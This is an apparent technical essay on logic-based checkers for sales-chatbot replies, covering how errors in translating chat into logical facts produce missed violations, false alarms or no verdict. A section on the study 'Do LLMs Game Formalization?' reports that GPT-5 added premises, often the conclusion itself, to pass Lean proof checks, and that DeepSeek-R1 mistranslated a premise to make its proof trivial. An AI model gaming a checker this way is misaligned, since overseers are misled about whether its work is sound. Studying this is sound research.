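The phrases between asterisks are the arguments, and the other words form the predicate's name. The sentence "Mario has the right to interpretation according to article 3" matches the template and becomes:

```
has_according_to('Mario', 'right_to_interpretation', 'Article_3').
```

For the claim about ProductX, a programmer could declare `*a speaker* claims that *a product* is *a property*`. The sentence "The chatbot claims that ProductX is environmentally friendly" would then yield a fact with the predicate `claims_that_is` and three arguments. The chatbot writes only "ProductX is environmentally friendly", but a program can use the chat log to add "The chatbot claims that".

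Rules use the same kind of sentence. A simplified ban on generic green claims could read:

```
a claim is a violation
if the claim is generic
and the claim comes from a trader
and it is not the case that
    a certificate supports the claim.
```

A lawyer can check a rule written in Logical English without knowing Prolog, but the phrase "it is not the case that" may mislead them. Logical English turns it into negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. The main example from Sartor and colleagues is an EU rule that gives suspects a right to translated documents if they don't understand the language of the proceedings. In the test case, Mario's proceedings are in Dutch, and the facts don't include whether he understands Dutch. The program grants him the right because it cannot prove that he does.

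Logical English also lets users mark a fact as unknown with the phrase "it is unknown whether". s(CASP), a solver for ASP programs, then tries both possibilities. In Mario's case, one explanation relies on the stated fact that his document is a charge, and the other assumes that the authorities have declared it essential. If someone entered "it is unknown whether ProductX has an ecolabel", a checker could report that its verdict depends on this missing record.

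The explanations also show negative conditions, such as the one about Mario's Dutch, which an ordinary answer set leaves out. But in the 2022 version, s(CASP) could not translate a predicate nested inside another predicate into English, so a fact like `said(chatbot, 2, assert, ...)` would appear in the explanation partly as code.

### Generating the grammar with CNLWizard

Someone still has to write a grammar for each controlled language. In 2025, Caruso and colleagues presented CNLWizard, a tool that helps with this. The programmer lists the permitted sentence patterns in a short specification file, and CNLWizard generates a grammar and a Python function for each pattern. These functions turn the parsed sentences into code. Some are complete, and the programmer has to fill in the others.

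In the example from Caruso and colleagues, the sentence "An employee has a name and a salary" declares a predicate with two arguments. "There is an employee with name equal to 1, with salary equal to 2000" then becomes `employee(1, 2000)`. A shop could declare that a claim has a product and a property, and write:

```
There is a claim with product equal to productX,
with property equal to environmentally_friendly.
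```

The sentence labels each argument, which makes it hard to swap two by accident, but no one would write like that in a chat.

The generated functions give the programmer a lot of freedom. Caruso and colleagues show how one extra condition in a function adds a currency to the salary, producing the fact `employee(1, "2000USD")`. The salary is now text, so ASP could no longer add up the salaries, which the scheduling problem in the same example requires.

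The group measured the saving by counting the lines of code needed to cover four sets of problem descriptions. CNLWizard needed 514 lines for all four, and an older tool, CNL2ASP, needed 2,936, counting only the parts that these problems required. Three of the four people behind CNLWizard had also worked on CNL2ASP. The comparison suggests that CNLWizard saves programming effort, but it did not involve users, so it doesn't show how easily people write correct sentences in the resulting languages.

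### Policies and scripted replies, but not free text

A controlled language suits a written policy well. The few people who write the policy can learn the permitted patterns, and if a sentence falls outside the grammar, they see an error and rephrase it. The program then applies the policy to thousands of chats.

Scripted replies are also suitable. If a chatbot chooses from 200 prepared answers, the company can write each one in a controlled language or store the matching logical facts next to it. Someone can check every translation before a client sees the reply. A reply with a gap, such as "ProductX costs [price]", needs only a template with one argument.

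Clients have no reason to learn any of this. Most of their messages would fail to parse, and the few that parsed could be misinterpreted, which is worse. Suppose one client writes "I bought a kettle with a voucher" and another writes "I bought a kettle with a broken lid". Attempto's rule attaches both phrases to the buying. This is right for the voucher, but it leaves the second kettle without a recorded defect. The client never sees the paraphrase and could not be expected to correct it.

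Replies that a language model composes freely have the same problem. A company could instruct the model to write only permitted sentences, but clients would then get stilted answers just to make checking easier.

### A procedure for language models

A language model can try to translate almost any sentence, including one with spelling mistakes or missing words, but its output needs tight limits because the checker's rules recognise only certain facts.

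In their October 2026 survey of this field, Brunello and colleagues divide the work into choosing a vocabulary and translating into an existing one. Most published systems have the model do both at once. This is a poor choice for a checker, and it makes inconsistency more likely, as when GPT-5.2 alternated between `study` and `studies`. Brunello and colleagues also recommend supplying the meaning of each name in English, because a name alone doesn't determine what it means.

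A prompt for the ProductX example could therefore contain the recent messages and these instructions:

```
List what the chatbot's last message claims, asks or takes for granted.
Write one fact per line, in the form says(Act, Content).
Act is assert, ask or presuppose.
Content is one of:
  has(Product, Property)    the product has the property
  neg(Content)              the content is not the case
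  possible(Content)         the content may be the case
  other                     anything these forms cannot express
Products: productX, productY
Properties:
  environmentally_friendly  good for the environment in general
  recyclable                people can recycle it
Write facts only, with no rules or comments.
```

For the usual sentence, the model should output `says(assert, has(productX, environmentally_friendly)).` A program then adds the speaker and turn number from the chat log to produce the `said(...)` form. The model doesn't need to write those two details and might get them wrong.

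The prompt asks the model to write only facts, because a rule written by the model would change the standard that the checker applies. The list of predicates must leave out any predicate whose facts should come from the company's records. Suppose the chatbot writes "ProductX is environmentally friendly, it has the EU Ecolabel", and the model outputs `award(productX, eu_ecolabel)`. If the checker accepts this fact, it is using the chatbot's own statement as proof of the chatbot's claim.

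Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee anything, so a short Prolog program should inspect each line:

```
accept(Text, Fact) :-
    term_string(Text, Fact),
    ground(Fact),
    allowed(Fact).

allowed(says(Act, Content)) :-
    member(Act, [assert, ask, presuppose]),
    content(Content).

content(other).
content(has(X, P))   :- product(X), property(P).
content(neg(C))      :- content(C).
content(possible(C)) :- content(C).
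```

`term_string` converts the text into a Prolog term and raises an error if it can't. `ground` rejects terms that contain a variable, which catches names mistakenly capitalized, such as `ProductX`. `allowed` compares the remaining terms with the permitted forms, using lists of `product(...)` and `property(...)` facts. It rejects `eco_friendly`, the `award` fact above and any rule.

If one line fails, the program should hold back all the facts from that message, since the remaining ones may misrepresent it. The program can send the error to the model and ask it to try again, which Brunello and colleagues describe as the most common kind of verification. Another method restricts the model as it writes, so it can only produce text that fits the grammar. After a few failures, or if the output contains `other`, the translator should abstain and send the message to a person. Only facts that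 pass the check go to the solver.

The entry `other` is important because, without it, a model translating "ProductX is kind to your wallet" may choose the nearest permitted property, and the result will pass every check.

### Letting a logic program run the conversation

A logic program can also determine what the chatbot says. Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas has built chatbots that work this way, and *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes them. In these chatbots, a language model only converts the user's words into predicates and the program's output back into English.

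One of these chatbots, AutoConcierge, recommends restaurants. GPT-4 receives a list of permitted predicates and translates each message into them, and another component updates the record of what the user wants. An ASP program then checks whether the record includes the type of food, the price range and the desired customer rating. If any of these is missing, the chatbot asks the user for it. Otherwise, the program looks for a restaurant that fits.

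In the printed conversation, the user will eat anything "except curry", and the record becomes:

```
not_require('food type',['Indian','Thai'])
```

The vocabulary apparently has types of cuisine but no dishes, so GPT-4 excluded two whole cuisines. Similarly, "less than fifteen dollars" becomes `cheap`, which drops the number. These guesses are sensible for a restaurant guide but would be errors in a checker, since a rule about a price limit needs the actual price.

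With this design, a checker would still have to translate the chatbot's finished replies. The program already has the facts behind each reply, but the language model that writes the reply can add to them. When the user asks for the restaurant's address, AutoConcierge gives it and adds that the restaurant offers "delicious food at an affordable price". None of the predicates printed with the conversation is about taste. A sales chatbot could add "environmentally friendly" in the same way.

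Zeng does not evaluate the chatbots themselves. The only figure comes from a preliminary test of GPT-3.5 on 500 restaurant descriptions, each paired with the information it should contain. With eleven examples in the prompt, the model reached 89.33% accuracy. No whole number out of 500 gives that percentage, so it can't be the share of descriptions the model translated without error. If the score counts individual pieces of information, that share was probably lower. Zeng concludes that GPT-3.5 is "fully capable" of the conversion, which is too strong a claim given about one error in ten on short texts about a single subject. Current models would presumably do better.

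### Combining a model with a grammar

The two approaches can also be combined, with a language model rewriting free text in a controlled language and a grammar translating the result. Caruso and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Borroto Santana, Kareem and Ricca that translates ordinary English into ASP this way, and say that the intermediate step improved the language models' performance. They suggest that CNLWizard could supply the controlled languages for it.

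The main advantage for a checker is that a person can compare two English sentences more easily than a sentence and a piece of code. Suppose the chatbot writes "You won't find a greener kettle than ProductX!" and the model rewrites this as "ProductX is environmentally friendly". Anyone who reads both can see that the comparison with other kettles is missing. The grammar can't detect the omission because it receives only the second sentence, which it translates correctly.

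*Euclid-MCP* (2026) describes a related tool for policies. Language models can write business rules and security constraints in a restricted language, which the tool translates into Prolog, with safety checks and error reports.

*NL2LOGIC* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree instead of a controlled language. The system uses a language model to identify only the outermost structure of a sentence, such as an "or" between two statements. The model rewrites each part as its own sentence, and the system repeats the process until only simple statements remain. Ordinary code then converts the finished tree into a formula. Across twelve language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, 99% of the formulas had valid syntax. The system was also 30% better on average than the strongest earlier method at predicting whether a conclusion follows from a text.

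One of the examples printed in the paper shows how little valid syntax guarantees. The sentence is about Rina, who is either a student unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. The formula makes her either a student who is aware or a non-student who is not:

```
(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))
```

This would be correct only if the predicate `Aware` meant "unaware". A solver would accept the formula without complaint.

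### SCOPE and predicates in plain English

The system in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a written policy into a Python program without using logical facts. The program's predicates are questions in English with a fixed set of answers, usually yes and no. For the ban on green claims, one question might be whether a message praises a product's effect on the environment in general terms. The Python code selects the part of the text each question applies to, counts things where necessary, and combines the answers into a verdict.

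A small language model answers each question. It receives only the question and the relevant text, not the policy, and must answer without reasoning first. Nobody has to maintain a list of synonyms, since the model can recognise "kind to the planet" by itself. But the model then makes the legal judgement, as a translator would if it output `generic(c1)`. The program's record shows which question led to the verdict, but not why the model answered yes.

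SCOPE begins with the whole policy as a single question. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then looks for wrong verdicts and rewrites or splits the questions that seem to have caused them. It also writes new cases that the program is likely to get wrong. The training examples have labels only for the final verdict, so Claude has to infer which answer probably caused a wrong verdict. The main results also measure only the accuracy of the verdicts, not that of each predicate.

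Mazza and Levi tested four tasks. In Escalation, the one closest to checking a sales chat, the task is to check whether a support agent handed a conversation over exactly when it should have, which is after the client had raised the same unsolved problem at least three times. The other three concern a critic of fitness advice, an AI agent's research plan, and the parts of a screen a user is referring to.

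| Task | gpt-5.4-nano, simple prompt | gpt-5.4-nano with AFlow | gpt-5.4-nano with SCOPE | gpt-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness critic | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Escalation | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Research plan | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Parts of a screen | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The scores are shares of correct verdicts, except in the last row, which measures the overlap between the chosen parts and the correct ones. AFlow is an earlier method that also builds programs out of calls to a language model. SCOPE helps the small model a great deal, but gpt-5.5 with a high reasoning setting does better on every task just by reading the whole policy. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the programs that SCOPE had built for gpt-5.4-nano, it scored 0.91 on escalation and 0.89 on the parts of a screen, higher than gpt-5.5 on both.

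The programs also gave more consistent results. Over five runs of the screen task, the answer changed in 5% to 7% of cases with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Qwen3-235B, compared with 37% with gpt-5.5. Consistency may matter more than a few points of accuracy to a company that has to justify its verdicts.

Splitting a policy doesn't always help. For the fitness critic with the stronger gemini-3.5-flash, the search ended with a single question, so the best program was a better prompt. The tests are also small, with 163 to 371 examples per task before the group set some aside for training. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, the company that built the benchmark.

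### PrologMCP on simple logic problems

Two other 2026 papers test translation into logic directly, but on logic problems rather than chat. Each problem is a short text that lists the premises, followed by a question.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to Prolog through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside tools. The model writes a program and a query, Prolog runs them, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt. One tool also suggests similar names when the model looks up a predicate that doesn't exist, which should help with pairs such as `like` and `likes`.

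Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both answered all 400 problems correctly with this method. Without Prolog or extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 76.2%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.8% without Prolog.

The differences were clearer on 200 harder problems, which depended on an unusual meaning of "not". A negated condition in a rule was tested only against the facts stated at the start, not against anything derived later. With Prolog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 99%. Without Prolog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning scored 95% and o4-mini scored 94%. Every model's prompt included an explanation of this meaning, but only the Prolog programs applied it mechanically.

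These scores are weak evidence of how well the system would translate ordinary prose. A program generated the problems, and their sentences, such as "if someone is kind then they are smart", already have nearly the form of a Prolog rule. Every translation worked at the first attempt, so the test never used the repair loop, as Mensfelt and colleagues acknowledge.

### Fabricated, mistranslated and omitted premises

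The other study looks for errors that can go unnoticed when the answer is correct. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 problems from two collections, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean 4, a language in which a program can check proofs, and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean verifies that the proof follows from the translated premises, but it has no access to the original English.

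Kim and colleagues sort the possible errors into four classes. A model can mistranslate a premise, for instance by dropping "not" or swapping two arguments. It can fabricate a premise that the text doesn't contain. It can omit a premise or one of its conditions. Finally, it can create a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows in classical logic.

They first let each model translate and prove in one step, three times per problem. Lean accepted between 94.6% and 99.3% of the outputs, depending on the model and the collection. On FOLIO, 85.3% of GPT-5's accepted answers and 86.6% of DeepSeek-R1's were right. On Multi-LogiEval, the figures were 72.2% and 70.5%. In further runs, they told the models which answer to prove, and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Neither model cheated systematically, and both usually reported failure when they could not find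 a proof. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, rated the translation faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers from these one-step runs.

The results changed when the group separated the two steps. The model first translated the premises, and then received its translation back with an instruction to write the proof and leave the premises alone. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs anyway, while DeepSeek-R1 did so once. After excluding two cases with faulty problems, Claude Opus 4.5 sorted GPT-5's additions:

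| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself, as a premise | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| Something with no basis in the text or in common knowledge | 13 |
| A premise that caused a contradiction | 12 |
| Something else | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

On problems where GPT-5 fabricated premises in some runs but not others, the runs with fabrications averaged 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without. This fits the idea that GPT-5 added premises after a proof without them had failed.

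DeepSeek-R1 made its errors earlier, during translation. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise links Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading would make the proof trivial. The final answer was correct, and the judge missed the error. GPT-5 kept Tokyo and the last Olympics separate, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, but still answered "uncertain".

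The count of fabrications is fairly reliable, because a program can compare the premises before and after the second step. Mistranslations are harder to count. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 changed a design by Max into a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed to detect that error too. The classes also overlap. Kim and colleagues call the Olympic error a mistranslation in one place and an omission in another.

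A translator for a chat checker has no conclusion to prove, provided that nobody shows it the rules or the verdict that the company would prefer. This removes the most obvious reason to fabricate. But the retry loop creates a similar pressure, because a model whose output keeps failing can change the content until it passes. The format check from the procedure above stops only some of the errors:

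| Error | Example | Does the check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion given as a fact | `violation(2)` | Yes |
| Fabricated claim | The chatbot wrote only that ProductX is in stock, and the model adds that it is recyclable | No |
| Missing "not" | `has(productX, recyclable)` for "ProductX isn't recyclable" | No |
| Wrong property | `recyclable` for "environmentally friendly" | No |
| Omitted claim | The model translates only the first of two sentences | No |
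| Contradiction | The model asserts `p` and `neg(p)` for a message that contains only one of them | Only with an added rule |

In their survey, Brunello and colleagues reach much the same view of the field. They consider syntax checks a dependable improvement for all kinds of models but call checking the meaning an open challenge. Solvers can find contradictions but can't compare a formula with an English sentence. Other language models can attempt the comparison, or several translations of one message can be checked against each other, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

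Brunello and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different papers. Some tests give the model a vocabulary and others don't, which helps explain why researchers have reported both strong and poor results. An earlier study by the same group also found many ambiguous or incorrect reference formulas in the part of FOLIO that Kim and colleagues drew on, although they used a revised version and excluded some faulty problems.

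According to the survey, once the vocabulary is fixed, strong reasoning models need only a simple prompt to work step by step. A smaller model with extra training on a company's own kind of text can also do well and costs less to run. That training requires many messages paired with the correct facts, and none of the seven datasets in the survey's main comparison consists of customer chats.

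## How a translation error changes the verdict

When a wrong fact gets past the format check, its effect on the verdict depends on where the rule uses it. The slogan rule requires `answer(e)`, where `e` again stands for `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, and makes an exception if the program contains `relevant(e)`. Suppose the translator supplies both facts and bases `relevant(e)` on the client's question. It can omit or invent either fact, so there are four cases.

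In the first two cases, the chatbot breaks the rule by replying with the slogan when the client asks about the features of ProductX, but a translation error makes the program miss the violation. In the first, the translator can't parse the reply, so `answer(e)` is missing and the rule doesn't fire. In the second, the translator mistakes the client's general question for one about the environment and adds `relevant(e)`, so the exception blocks the rule.

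In the other two cases, the chatbot does nothing wrong, but a translation error produces a false alarm. Suppose the client asks whether ProductX is environmentally friendly and the chatbot says that it is. If the translator omits the question, and therefore `relevant(e)`, the rule fires. Or suppose the chatbot writes that ProductX is kind to your wallet, and the translator matches this to the nearest permitted property and wrongly adds `answer(e)`.

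| | Fact the rule requires: `answer(e)` | Fact under "not": `relevant(e)` |
|---|---|---|
| The translator loses it | Miss | False alarm |
| The translator invents it | False alarm | Miss |

A wrong property counts as two errors, a missing claim and an added one. If the translator outputs `recyclable(productX)` for the slogan, the checker may miss the real violation and report one that didn't occur.

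*Online Learning of Event Definitions* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2016) lists the same four combinations for programs that recognise events in surveillance video, such as two people walking together. Some rules start an event and others end it. An event continues unless the program derives an end, so the condition for continuing applies a "not" to the ending rules. The program misses an event if no starting rule fires or an ending rule fires wrongly. It reports a false event if a starting rule fires wrongly or no ending rule fires.

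### Longer rules

When rules build on each other, a fact behaves like `answer(e)` if the number of "not"s between it and the verdict is zero or even, and like `relevant(e)` if the number is odd. In the program for the EU ban on generic green claims, `award(productX, eu_ecolabel)` helps to derive `proven`, and there is one "not" between `proven` and the verdict, so the program raises a false alarm if it lacks the award fact. If a programmer adds the condition `not expired(Product, Scheme)` to the rule for `proven`, there are two "not"s between `expired` and the verdict. If the program then lacks the fact that an ecolabel has expired, it accepts the old label as proof and misses the violation.

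Some facts can excuse one statement and also break a rule themselves. For example, "ProductX uses 30% less plastic than last year's model" can excuse a green slogan in the same message by making it specific, but a rule against false figures would also check the 30% claim. If the translator drops the sentence, the checker may wrongly flag the slogan and, if the figure is false, fail to catch it.

The way a rule is written therefore determines whether a missing fact causes a miss or a false alarm. The rule about competitors that Dyoub and colleagues learned in 2019 makes it unethical to speak badly of another company. It has four conditions, none with a "not", so losing any of the four facts causes a miss, and no omission can cause a false alarm. Their two versions of the slimming rule express the same rule of conduct but fail in opposite ways. The 2019 version uses the condition `not_SupportEvidence(V)`,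 which is an ordinary predicate despite its name, so if that fact is missing, the rule does not fire and a violation is missed. The 2020 version uses `not verifiedcertificate(A)`, so a missing fact triggers the rule and leads to a false alarm.

### False alarms that come from silence

The prototype never translates the client's question, so it always uses the default that Dyoub and colleagues chose, which treats slogans as irrelevant. The checker therefore reports every slogan it recognises, even when the client has just asked whether ProductX is environmentally friendly. The number of false alarms depends on how often clients ask such questions, which has nothing to do with the chatbot's conduct.

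A better translator for the replies would make this worse. If it recognised twice as many slogans, the checker would catch more violations, but it would also report every additional slogan that answers a client's question.

Adding the missing fact by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because `relevant(environmentally_friendly(productX))` has no argument for the client or the message. If the fact stays in the checker's knowledge base, the checker will accept the slogan in every later chat. It will no longer raise false alarms about the slogan, but it will miss the cases in which the client asked about something else.

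The translator would have to read the client's messages, and a rule could then derive relevance separately for each reply. When the translator fails, the result would still depend on the default. For example, if a client writes "I'm trying to buy less harmful stuff" instead of asking a question and the translator outputs nothing, the checker again treats the slogan as irrelevant.

### No answer set, no verdict and "ethical"

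A translation error can also leave the checker without any verdict. There are two ways for this to happen, and it is easy to confuse both with approval:

| Outcome | What Clingo returns | Usual cause | What it says about the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer set | "UNSATISFIABLE" | Facts or rules that conflict | Nothing, and the same goes for every other reply in the program |
| Answer set without a verdict | A set of facts with neither `ethical(...)` nor `unethical(...)` | No rule fired | Nothing |
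| Explicit approval | A set that contains `ethical(...)` | A rule for approval fired | The reply meets the conditions of that rule |

Dyoub and colleagues run the first two together, but a program like theirs normally has an answer set even when no rule fires.

The program has exactly one answer set because the solver can work through it in layers, starting with the facts. `unethical` depends on the facts and on the absence of `relevant`, and no rule leads back from `unethical` to `relevant`, so the solver can determine what is relevant before it determines what is unethical. If no rule fires, the answer set contains only the input facts. Even a program with no facts or rules has an answer set, the empty one. *Static Analysis of Logic Programs via Boolean Networks* (2024) lists layered programs, which logicians call stratified, among the first classes that researchers studied for having a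 single answer set. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) adds that an ASP program coincides with a Prolog program if it has no cycles through negation and no constraints, which are rules that forbid a combination of facts.

The answer set disappears when a conclusion depends on its own absence. Costantini (2004), who later helped to build the prototype, traces the problem to such loops, called odd cycles. Suppose someone adds this rule, on the theory that a slogan becomes a legitimate topic once the checker has reported it:

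```
relevant(V) :- unethical(V).
```

If the slogan is unethical, it is also relevant, and the slogan rule no longer makes it unethical. If it isn't unethical, nothing makes it relevant, and the slogan rule fires. No set of facts passes the test. A different loop gives too many answer sets:

```
relevant(V) :- answer(V), not unethical(V).
```

Together with the slogan rule, this produces one answer set in which the slogan is unethical and another in which it is relevant. Clingo normally stops after the first one it finds, so the verdict would depend on the order of its search. Such loops get harder to spot as the number of rules grows. Deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete for programs in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

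Translation errors rarely create loops, because the translator writes facts, not rules. They can still leave the program with no answer set if the wrong facts contradict each other or violate a constraint.

Most often, an error leads to an answer set without a verdict, but several different situations produce the same result. The translator may have output nothing or used a name that appears in none of the rules. The reply may concern a subject that the rules don't cover. Or the checker may have applied a rule together with its exception. In that last case, nothing in the printed program derives `ethical(...)`, so the prototype will probably start learning a new rule even though the existing one worked correctly.

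A missing verdict has so many causes that the company can't treat it as approval. The default rule from 2020 does treat it as approval in most of these cases, because it approves every answer that the program doesn't reject. Suppose the chatbot uses the slogan and the translator outputs `answer(eco_friendly(productX))`, a name that is missing from the list of slogans. The default rule then approves the violation. If the translator outputs nothing, the default rule has no answer to approve, and the checker doesn't report the violation.

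A safer program approves a reply only if a rule covers its subject, and it takes its list of messages from the chat log:

```
ethical(A)   :- answer(A), covered(A), not unethical(A).
unchecked(T) :- message(T), not translated(T).
```

`covered` would list the claims for which the company has complete rules. `unchecked` reports every message from which the translator produced no facts. It can do this because `message(T)` doesn't come from the translator.

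### Wrong facts as training examples

When the checker gives no verdict, the prototype starts looking for a new rule. Suppose again that the translator writes `eco_friendly` and the checker finds no rule. A human expert reads the English sentence and correctly labels it unethical. ILED, the learning program, then looks for a rule that explains the label, even though one line in the translator's dictionary would have fixed the problem.

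If `answer(...)` is the only fact the program has about the case, ILED may learn the rule that every answer is unethical. Its runs on the slimming claims also began with that rule. In the 2019 run, it also stored a longer version of the rule containing all the conditions that were true of the first example, including `not_SupportEvidence(V)`. The second case was an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so ILED took `not_SupportEvidence(V)` from the stored version and added it to the rule.

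This method depends on complete facts. If the translator had omitted `not_SupportEvidence(...)` from the first case, the stored version would contain only `answer(V)`, which is also true of the acceptable answer. ILED would be unable to distinguish the two and would stop without a solution. The failure would appear at the second case, even though every fact there is correct.

The printed run is inconsistent because of a missing fact. The third case, an emotional sales pitch labelled unethical, contains no `not_SupportEvidence(...)`. By then the rule requires that fact, so it doesn't cover the case, yet the table lists the rule as unchanged. If missing evidence is read as a denial, the rule does cover the case, but the revised rules would then also condemn the fourth case, an acceptable answer with no evidence listed.

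A wrong fact can also lead to a rule that looks perfectly sound. Suppose the chatbot writes, "ProductX is a healthy way to lose weight, and it's in stock." The translator keeps only the second half, and the expert labels the reply unethical because of the first. The next case is an acceptable answer about delivery times. If the templates allow it, ILED will learn:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), mentions_stock(V).
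```

The rule fits every example. The checker now reports every reply that mentions stock, including those that the translator gets right, so an error in one sentence affects all later ones. The error may be discovered when an expert labels an ordinary remark about stock as acceptable. ILED then stops because it has no other condition to add.

In the 2019 design, the learner receives the translated sentences directly. In the 2021 prototype, the interface displays the translation, so the expert who supplies the example could correct its facts. But to do that, the expert has to compare the facts with the chat, which is a different task from judging whether the reply was ethical.

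In *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014) explicitly assume that ILED's examples contain no contradictions or missing knowledge, and they treat everything the data don't mention as false. They tested ILED on 1,000 hand-picked, error-free examples from real surveillance video whose human annotations contained some mistakes. ILED's precision and recall were at least 98.7% on these examples, but the test doesn't show how well ILED works when some facts are wrong.

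The same group's 2016 system, OLED, tolerates some errors. It scores each candidate rule by how often it is right and adds a condition only when the best candidate is clearly ahead of the second best. The lead has to exceed a margin:

```
margin = sqrt( ln(1/d) / (2n) )
```

Here `n` is the number of examples and `d` is the accepted risk of choosing wrongly. With a risk of 5% and a lead of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, OLED needs about 150 examples for a single condition, whereas XHAIL learned the whole slogan rule from five. Dyoub and colleagues would lose much of that advantage if they had to allow for a faulty translator. More examples would not help if the translator made the same mistake every time, because the wrong fact would then be the regular pattern in the data.

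### A clear explanation of something nobody said

A translation error also affects the justification for the verdict. Suppose the chatbot writes "ProductX is kind to your wallet" and the translator outputs the usual fact for "environmentally friendly". The checker can then report that the answer is unethical because "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan and nothing shows that it is relevant. This report describes the solver's reasoning accurately, but the chatbot never said that ProductX was environmentally friendly.

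A human employee who gets this notice will remember writing something else and can object. A notice about a chatbot probably goes to a manager or into a monthly total, where no one would notice the mistake unless the original sentence appears next to the fact.

Dyoub and colleagues (2020) argue that justified trust in a machine requires both verified ethical behaviour and the ability to explain its decisions. Explanations help a manager correct a wrong rule. But when a translated fact is wrong, a clear explanation may persuade the manager to accept a verdict they would have checked if they had seen only a warning. Explanations also don't help with missed violations, because the checker explains only the violations it reports.

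### What a proof would cover

The correctness proof that Dyoub and colleagues have in mind concerns the checker:

```
for every set of facts F:   check(F) = spec(F)
```

`check(F)` is the verdict the checker derives from the facts, and `spec(F)` is the verdict the specification assigns to them. Proving that the two match is easy for the slogan rule, because the program has one answer set and only one rule that concludes `unethical`. So it derives `unethical(V)` exactly when the facts include `sensitiveSlogan(V)` and `answer(V)` but not `relevant(V)`. The same proof holds for the program as printed in the paper, which lacks the `answer(...)` wrapper, although the rule never fires there.

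The company needs something else:

```
for every chat X:   check(translate(X)) = judge(X)
```

`judge(X)` is the verdict a competent person would reach after reading the chat. Getting from the first line to the second also requires showing that `spec(translate(X))` equals `judge(X)`. For that, the facts must preserve what matters in the chat, the records must be complete wherever a rule uses "not", and the specification must agree with the person's judgement. For open-ended chat, only testing can support these assumptions.

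If experts cannot write down all the rules in advance, which is why Dyoub and colleagues use machine learning, then no full specification exists against which to prove the learned rules correct. If the learned rules themselves serve as the specification, a proof shows only that the solver applies them. The group acknowledges that acceptable behaviour depends on a correct specification, and it describes the completeness of the learned rules as an open issue. Each newly learned rule also changes the program, so earlier proofs may no longer hold.

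A developer can prove some narrower properties, for example that the checker never labels the same reply both ethical and unethical, or that adding a certificate never creates a violation of the ban on green claims. These proofs rule out some causes of a wrong verdict, so the developer can look for the error in the facts, the records or the wording of the rule.

### Two illustrative calculations

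No one has measured how often translation errors change verdicts in a sales chat. The two calculations below are illustrations with assumed numbers.

A longer answer is more likely to contain a translation error. If the translator gets each sentence right with probability 0.88, independently of the others, it translates all of a five-sentence answer correctly with probability 0.88⁵, or about 53%. With 0.95 per sentence, the result is 77%. These per-sentence probabilities match the scores of Talk2Prolog (0.88) and of GPT-5.2 in its best setting (0.95), but those scores come from queries about textbook sentences, and chat sentences are probably harder to translate.

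Real errors are not independent. If the translator can't recognize the product's new name, it may fail on all five sentences, and if it resolves the first "it" correctly, the next ones become easier. When errors cluster, more answers are translated entirely correctly and the rest contain more mistakes. In the extreme case, the five sentences succeed or fail together, and the share of answers translated entirely correctly rises from 53% to 88%. If no answer contained more than one error, that share would fall to 40%.

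Many errors also don't change the verdict. If only one of the five sentences matters to the rule, the checker gets the facts it needs about 88% of the time, as long as the translator doesn't invent a relevant fact from the other four. A checker with many rules benefits less, because more sentences matter. The sentences that matter may also be harder than average, since advertising slogans tend to use unusual wording.

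The second calculation concerns the reports that reach a manager. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 1% of them break a rule. The checker catches 88% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other answers.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 583 | 9,417 | 10,000 |

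Of the 583 reports, 88 are right, or about 15%, so a manager would have to read between six and seven reports on average to find one violation. If the checker caught 95% of violations, the share would rise only to 16%. Cutting the false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 47%. The slogan rule's default makes that cut harder, because it can cause many false alarms even if the translator handles every reply perfectly.

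If errors depend on each other, the expected totals stay the same, but the actual totals vary more from one batch of answers to the next. All 495 false alarms might come from one dictionary entry that treats "green" as an environmental claim, which a programmer could fix in a minute. During a promotion for green kettles, the same entry could produce thousands of false alarms in a day. The 12 misses might also share one phrase, in which case the checker would never catch that kind of violation, even if its average accuracy were high.

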